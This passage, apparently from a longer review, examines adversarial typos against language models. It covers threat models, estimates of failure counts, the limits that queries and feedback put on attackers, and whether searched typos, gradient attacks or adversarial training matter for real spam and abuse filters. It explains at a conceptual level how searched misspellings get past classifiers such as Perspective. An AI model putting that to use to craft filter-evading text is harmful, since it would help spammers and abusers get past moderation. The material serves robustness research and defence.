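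Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider training on typos found by adversarial search more promising than correcting spelling, because it doesn't have to assume such narrow rules about typos. When they trained BERT on Charmer's one-edit attacks, the success rate of such attacks fell from 64.0% to 20.3%, but accuracy on clean reviews also fell, from 92.4% to 87.2%.

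## When do adversarial typos describe a risk that people face?

Whether a harmful typo matters in practice depends on the threat model, a description of who changes the text, why, what they know about the language model and what limits them. Most of the concerns researchers raise involve either a user who mistypes a message by accident or an opponent, such as a spammer, who picks a misspelling because it makes a filter fail.

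The risk to a careless user depends on the model's average accuracy on text with human typing errors. These errors count as human even when they look odd. The risk from an opponent depends on the most damaging typo they can find, given what they know and how many attempts they have. That typo needs to look natural only if someone checks the text.

### How often will accidental typos cause a failure?

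The expected number of failures per day, *F*, is the product of three factors:

$$F=N\times d\times h$$

Here *N* is the number of messages per day, *d* is the share of messages with an error in a decisive word (one that the answer depends on), and *h* is the chance that such an error changes the answer. The following values are illustrative:

- A service receives 10 million messages a day.
- 2% of them have an error in a decisive word.
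- 3% of those errors change the answer.

With these values, only 0.06% of messages fail, but the company running the service would have 6,000 failures to deal with every day. Someone who sends 20 messages a day would encounter one about once every 12 weeks and might never connect it with a typo.

Now suppose a search can find at least one harmful typo for 60% of the messages. Using 60% for *h* would give 120,000 failures a day, 20 times too many. Using it for both *d* and *h* would give 6 million, 1,000 times too many. The 60% doesn't measure how many messages people send, how often they mistype a decisive word, or how often their own typos are the harmful ones.

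A worst-case score can still put an upper limit on how many failures accidental typos cause. If a tester tries every typo in a realistic set and finds a harmful one for only 0.01% of messages, typos from that set can cause at most 1,000 failures a day in a system that receives 10 million similar messages daily. A low worst-case failure rate is therefore reassuring about accidental typos, provided the tester did try every typo in the set, but a high rate doesn't show how often such typos cause failures.

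The likelihood of each typo matters just as much at this scale. Under the rough typing model used earlier, a service whose users mean to write "mood" 10 million times a day would receive "moos" about 14,000 times and "mooP" about twice. A weakness that affects only "mooP" would hardly ever matter to those users, while one that affects "moos" would matter daily.

Failures also differ in how much harm they do. In 2017 Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook's translation system turned an Arabic phrase meaning "good morning" into "attack them". Ebrahimi and colleagues say the system confused two words that differ by a single character. They point out that "fish bicycle" would have been a much less dangerous mistranslation, but neither the average-case nor the worst-case score distinguishes between these two errors. Typos can also affect more than accuracy. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad,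 Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) found that accidental typos can shift a model's safety behaviour in either direction.

### When people correct the worst errors themselves

The share *d* should count only errors that remain when the user presses send, and this can change which kinds of typo matter most. For example, many users type Japanese words in Roman letters, which a program called an input method editor converts into Japanese characters. Someone who types "sanak" instead of "sanka" (participation) may get two unrelated characters and a stray *k*.

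In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) simulated such errors in 384 multiple-choice questions and tested eleven language models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters. They altered 10% of the eligible characters or words in each question. Swapped and replaced letters consistently lowered accuracy. Three other errors had little effect: choosing the wrong word among several that sound alike, typing English with the Japanese converter switched on, and using wide versions of letters and digits.

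A user who sees nonsense characters will probably fix them before sending the message. A wrong word that sounds like the right one is easier to miss, but it did little harm in the test. Users may therefore be most likely to fix the errors that do the most damage. If so, the everyday risk is smaller than the accuracy losses suggest.

The simulation may also exaggerate the effect of the slips. The program replaced a consonant with any other consonant, or a vowel with any other vowel, instead of using a neighbouring key. But it could make sound-alike errors only in words on a prepared list, so their small effect may be partly due to how few words it could change.

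### What limits a deliberate opponent?

An opponent can choose a harmful typo instead of waiting for one to occur by chance, but only if they can find one. The gap between random and searched respellings in the tests of Google's Perspective service gives an idea of how much choosing helps.

Pruthi and colleagues' worst-case figures describe an adversary who can query a classifier without limit, but the researchers acknowledge that a real adversary may get only a few queries. In the earlier counting example, cutting the attempts from 300 to five would lower the chance of success from 95% to about 5%. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) notes that a social media site might ban someone after their first attempt to post a prohibited image.

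The feedback an attacker gets matters as much as the number of attempts. DeepWordBug, TextBugger and Charmer all compare the model's scores for different versions of a text, but someone posting a comment may learn only whether the site accepted it. An attacker could search for typos using a similar model instead, but those typos may not work as well on the site's model.

The defender can respond too. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any fixed procedure for altering inputs produces a particular distribution of inputs, and a defender can collect examples and train on them. A test omits this response if it lets the attacker study a model that never changes afterwards.

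Most systems serve ordinary users and opponents at once. If a share π of the inputs comes from opponents, a simple estimate of overall accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{mixed}}=(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{avg}}+\pi\,\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{worst}}$$

Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, argues that it is usually unrealistic to assume that an attacker is never present or always present. In an image-recognition example that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary images is worth using only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

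The same calculation works for the film-review classifiers that Huang and colleagues tested against every combination of up to three keyboard slips. Their specially trained network scored 74.2% on clean text and 73.1% on the worst typos, compared with 79.8% and 10.3% for the ordinary one. The special training pays off when

$$(79.8-74.2)(1-\pi)<(73.1-10.3)\,\pi$$

which is true once π exceeds about 8.2%. A spam filter could easily receive more hostile text than that, but a service that answers maths questions probably doesn't.

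This estimate assumes that ordinary users type perfectly, that opponents always find the worst typo, and that every mistake is equally harmful. The last assumption is often wrong. Losing an important email, for instance, is worse than receiving one more piece of spam. If a mistake on an ordinary message were ten times as harmful as a mistake on a hostile one, the threshold would rise from 8.2% to about 47%.

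### Do real opponents search for typos?

Pruthi and colleagues call adversarial misspellings a "longstanding real-world" problem because spammers misspell words to get past filters while keeping the message readable. They add that people facing automated censorship online have adopted similar habits. By contrast, they say people rarely encounter attacks on image recognition outside academic research.

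This is good evidence that opponents exist and misspell words on purpose, but weaker evidence that they use anything like the searches in this field. A spammer can reuse a spelling that worked last week without computing a gradient or trying every edit. Pruthi and colleagues argue that a model that withstands the worst permitted typo also withstands every weaker method of choosing among the same typos. That argument works for a defence that succeeds, but a failure under exhaustive search doesn't show that a real spammer would find the same weakness. Pruthi and colleagues also tested their attack on film reviews and paraphrase detection, not on spam, so their accuracy figures don't show how a spam filter would cope.

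Gilmer and colleagues complain more broadly that much research on defences never identifies a plausible attacker. They looked for a real system where an attacker would need a change that people could not distinguish from the original, and found no compelling case. Their best-known example is the stop sign, which researchers have worried someone might subtly alter to fool a self-driving car. A vandal could knock the sign over instead, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

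The criticism by Gilmer and colleagues is mainly about images, and they explicitly exempt some earlier work on spam. They praise a paper in which Sculley, Wachman and Brodley identified misspelling as a common tactic of real spammers and designed a filter to withstand it. Both sides therefore accept misspelled spam as a real threat, and Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to start from what spammers do.

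Their complaint applies more strongly to attacks on chatbots' reasoning. Gan and colleagues searched for typos that made a model fail school maths problems. That search can be run without an attacker who wants the model to fail, but a security claim depends on there being one. A student has no reason to look for a typo that makes the model get their own question wrong, and a stranger usually can't edit the student's question. The experiment is easier to justify as a study of the model's weaknesses than as evidence of a security risk.

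Researchers who study network intrusion also doubt that real attackers use gradients. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the slogan "Real attackers don't compute gradients", since they could not identify one who did. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about intrusion detection and adds that outsiders normally can't see a deployed model's gradients or query it.

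Anyone can submit a comment to a website and compute gradients on an open language model. The typos that Gan and colleagues found on one open model also lowered the scores of several others. The lack of known cases is a reason to doubt that gradient-based typo attacks are common today, but it doesn't show that they would be difficult.

### Are character changes the realistic kind of attack?

Eger and Benz argue that character changes are more plausible than synonyms or paraphrases in settings such as spam and social media. They say a user would need to know a classifier's training data or inner workings, or have unlimited access to its predictions, to find a synonym that fools it. A user can misspell a word without any of these.

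However, the argument compares typos made by guesswork with synonyms found by search. A person can also replace a word with a synonym by guesswork, and finding the most damaging typo takes the same information as finding the most damaging synonym. Eger and Benz's case is strongest for the random edits they tested, which require no access to the model, and it doesn't automatically extend to typos found by search.

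Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, reach the opposite conclusion. They treat two synonym attacks as realistic and DeepWordBug's typos as unrealistic, giving "pKorly" for "poorly" as an example. In their test, a proofreading service removed 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful attacks but only 7.31% of those made by TextFooler, a synonym attack.

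That is a serious practical objection, since an attack that a spelling checker can undo doesn't threaten a system that uses one. But it doesn't show that the typos are unlike human errors, because a good checker would also correct "teh", which people often type. A synonym attack that gets past the checker isn't necessarily realistic either, since readers in the later study by some of the same researchers often suspected or mislabelled texts with replaced words.

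The dispute is partly about what "realistic" means. Eger and Benz ask what an ordinary person could produce, while Dyrmishi and colleagues ask what would get past a proofreader. A system's designer needs to know both, and also whether the system corrects spelling before the model receives the text.

### Does an attack have to go unnoticed?

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that researchers require changes to be imperceptible, a rule that real attackers don't follow. Someone who posts abuse wants it to pass the filter and readers to understand it, and an obviously altered message can do both. They therefore rank preserving the meaning and limiting the number of queries above making small or fluent changes. They also criticise earlier work for testing on tasks such as sentiment analysis, where few people have a motive to attack,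 and for assuming that attackers are experts in language technology.

Tonni and colleagues reply that people do check some kinds of text. A fake review has to get past the website's filter and then persuade customers. A phishing email, which tries to trick its recipient into revealing information, also has to get past a filter and then convince a person, and checking emails for errors is standard security advice. Chen and colleagues concede much of this by saying that spam and fake news work better when they look natural.

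Whether adversarial typos pose a risk depends on the reader's relationship to the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues describe people watching an illegal stream of a boxing match, who willingly accept visible changes to the picture because they want to see the fight. Members of a group who write in disguised spelling likewise accept the odd spelling because they want to read each other's messages. The recipient of a phishing email, by contrast, is the target, so anything that makes them suspicious can ruin the attack.

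A typo that looks human can still make readers suspicious of an attacker's message. A spelling mistake looks ordinary in a customer's review, but in an email from a bank it is a warning sign, even if the reader is sure a person made it. A phishing test would therefore have to measure whether readers trust the sender, as well as whether they suspect a computer made the typo.

### Can a search find errors that users will eventually make?

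Some research on typos found by search is useful even if nobody is attacking the model. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that errors found by optimisation are "still just errors" and worth removing if possible. *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, also separates adversarial examples as a research puzzle from adversarial examples as a practical threat. The hope is that a search can find weaknesses with little effort before users trigger them through ordinary typing mistakes.

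If a particular harmful typo occurred in one message in a million, a service with 10 million messages a day would receive it about ten times daily. A tester who sampled messages at random would need about 3 million for a 95% chance of finding it. A search such as Charmer might find it in roughly 1,300 model calls if the tester started with a sentence in which the typo does harm.

An adversarial search returns the most damaging typo, not the one people are most likely to make. Sperduti and Moreo observe that any artificial misspelling could plausibly occur naturally, but a developer's time is poorly spent on a typo that occurs once in several million attempts if a common one does nearly as much harm. A search for realistic risks should rank harmful typos by how likely people are to type them, using an error model like those in spelling correctors.

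If a typo chosen for one model also breaks others, the search has probably found a general weakness rather than a quirk of the first model's parameters. The results so far are mixed. Typos chosen for Mistral-7B transferred well to some models, but those chosen for BERT did much less harm to older classifiers. Even if many models share a weakness, people's typing errors may never trigger it.

A more direct test is to train a model on searched typos and see whether it performs better on human errors. Ebrahimi and colleagues did this in the 2018 translation experiment described earlier. The table compares their French BLEU scores on human errors and on clean text, and the last column divides the human-error score by the clean-text score.

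| Training text | Clean text | Human errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 37.5 | 19.2 | 51% |
| With random edits | 34.5 | 21.6 | 63% |
| With gradient-chosen edits | 37.2 | 23.7 | 64% |
| With human errors | 26.4 | 33.2 | 126% |

Training on gradient-chosen edits gave just under a third of the benefit of training on human errors, but it barely lowered the score on clean text. Training on human errors lowered that score by 11 points, and the resulting system translated misspelled French better than correct French. It had apparently adapted to text full of the listed misspellings, so it would not suit a service whose users spell most words correctly.

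The results are weaker evidence that the gradient search itself helps with human errors. The system trained on gradient-chosen edits beat the one trained on random edits by 2.1 points on human errors, but it also won by 2.7 points on clean text. On human errors, both systems kept about the same share of their clean-text scores. The system trained on random edits kept slightly more in German (72% against 68%) and Czech (63% against 61%). The gradient-trained system may have been a better translator in general, in which case the search did little more than random edits to prepare it for human errors.

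Mixed training gave a similar result, with no gain on human errors from gradient-chosen edits. One French system trained on scrambled words, neighbouring-key typos and human errors scored 30.7 on human errors. Another, trained with gradient-chosen edits in place of the neighbouring-key typos, scored 30.3, though it did better on clean text, at 37.8 compared with 34.6.

Training on one kind of attack doesn't always protect against another. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a film-review classifier on DeepWordBug's typos, which raised its accuracy against a synonym attack called PWWS from 12.22% to 19.57%. Training on TextFooler's synonyms raised it to 27.51%, and generating up to four times as many typos did not match that. In the same study, training on a generic attack gave full protection against a realistic one for detecting traffic from networks of hijacked computers, but little or none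 for detecting malicious software.

Adversarial training may not protect a model even against the kind of typo used in the training. In tests by Pruthi and colleagues, a letter swap chosen by search cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 64.1%. Adversarial training raised it only to 69.2%, while their spelling corrector raised it to 88.3%. A developer who finds a weakness by searching may therefore get better results from correcting the text than from retraining the model.

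A convincing test would use current models and human errors that never appeared in training. Developers could use the same amount of computing to test searched typos, random human-like typos and collected human errors, repair the weaknesses found with each, and then count the remaining failures on new messages from real users. If the repairs based on searched typos prevented more of those failures than the repairs based on random ones, searching for typos would be useful even for people whom no one is attacking.
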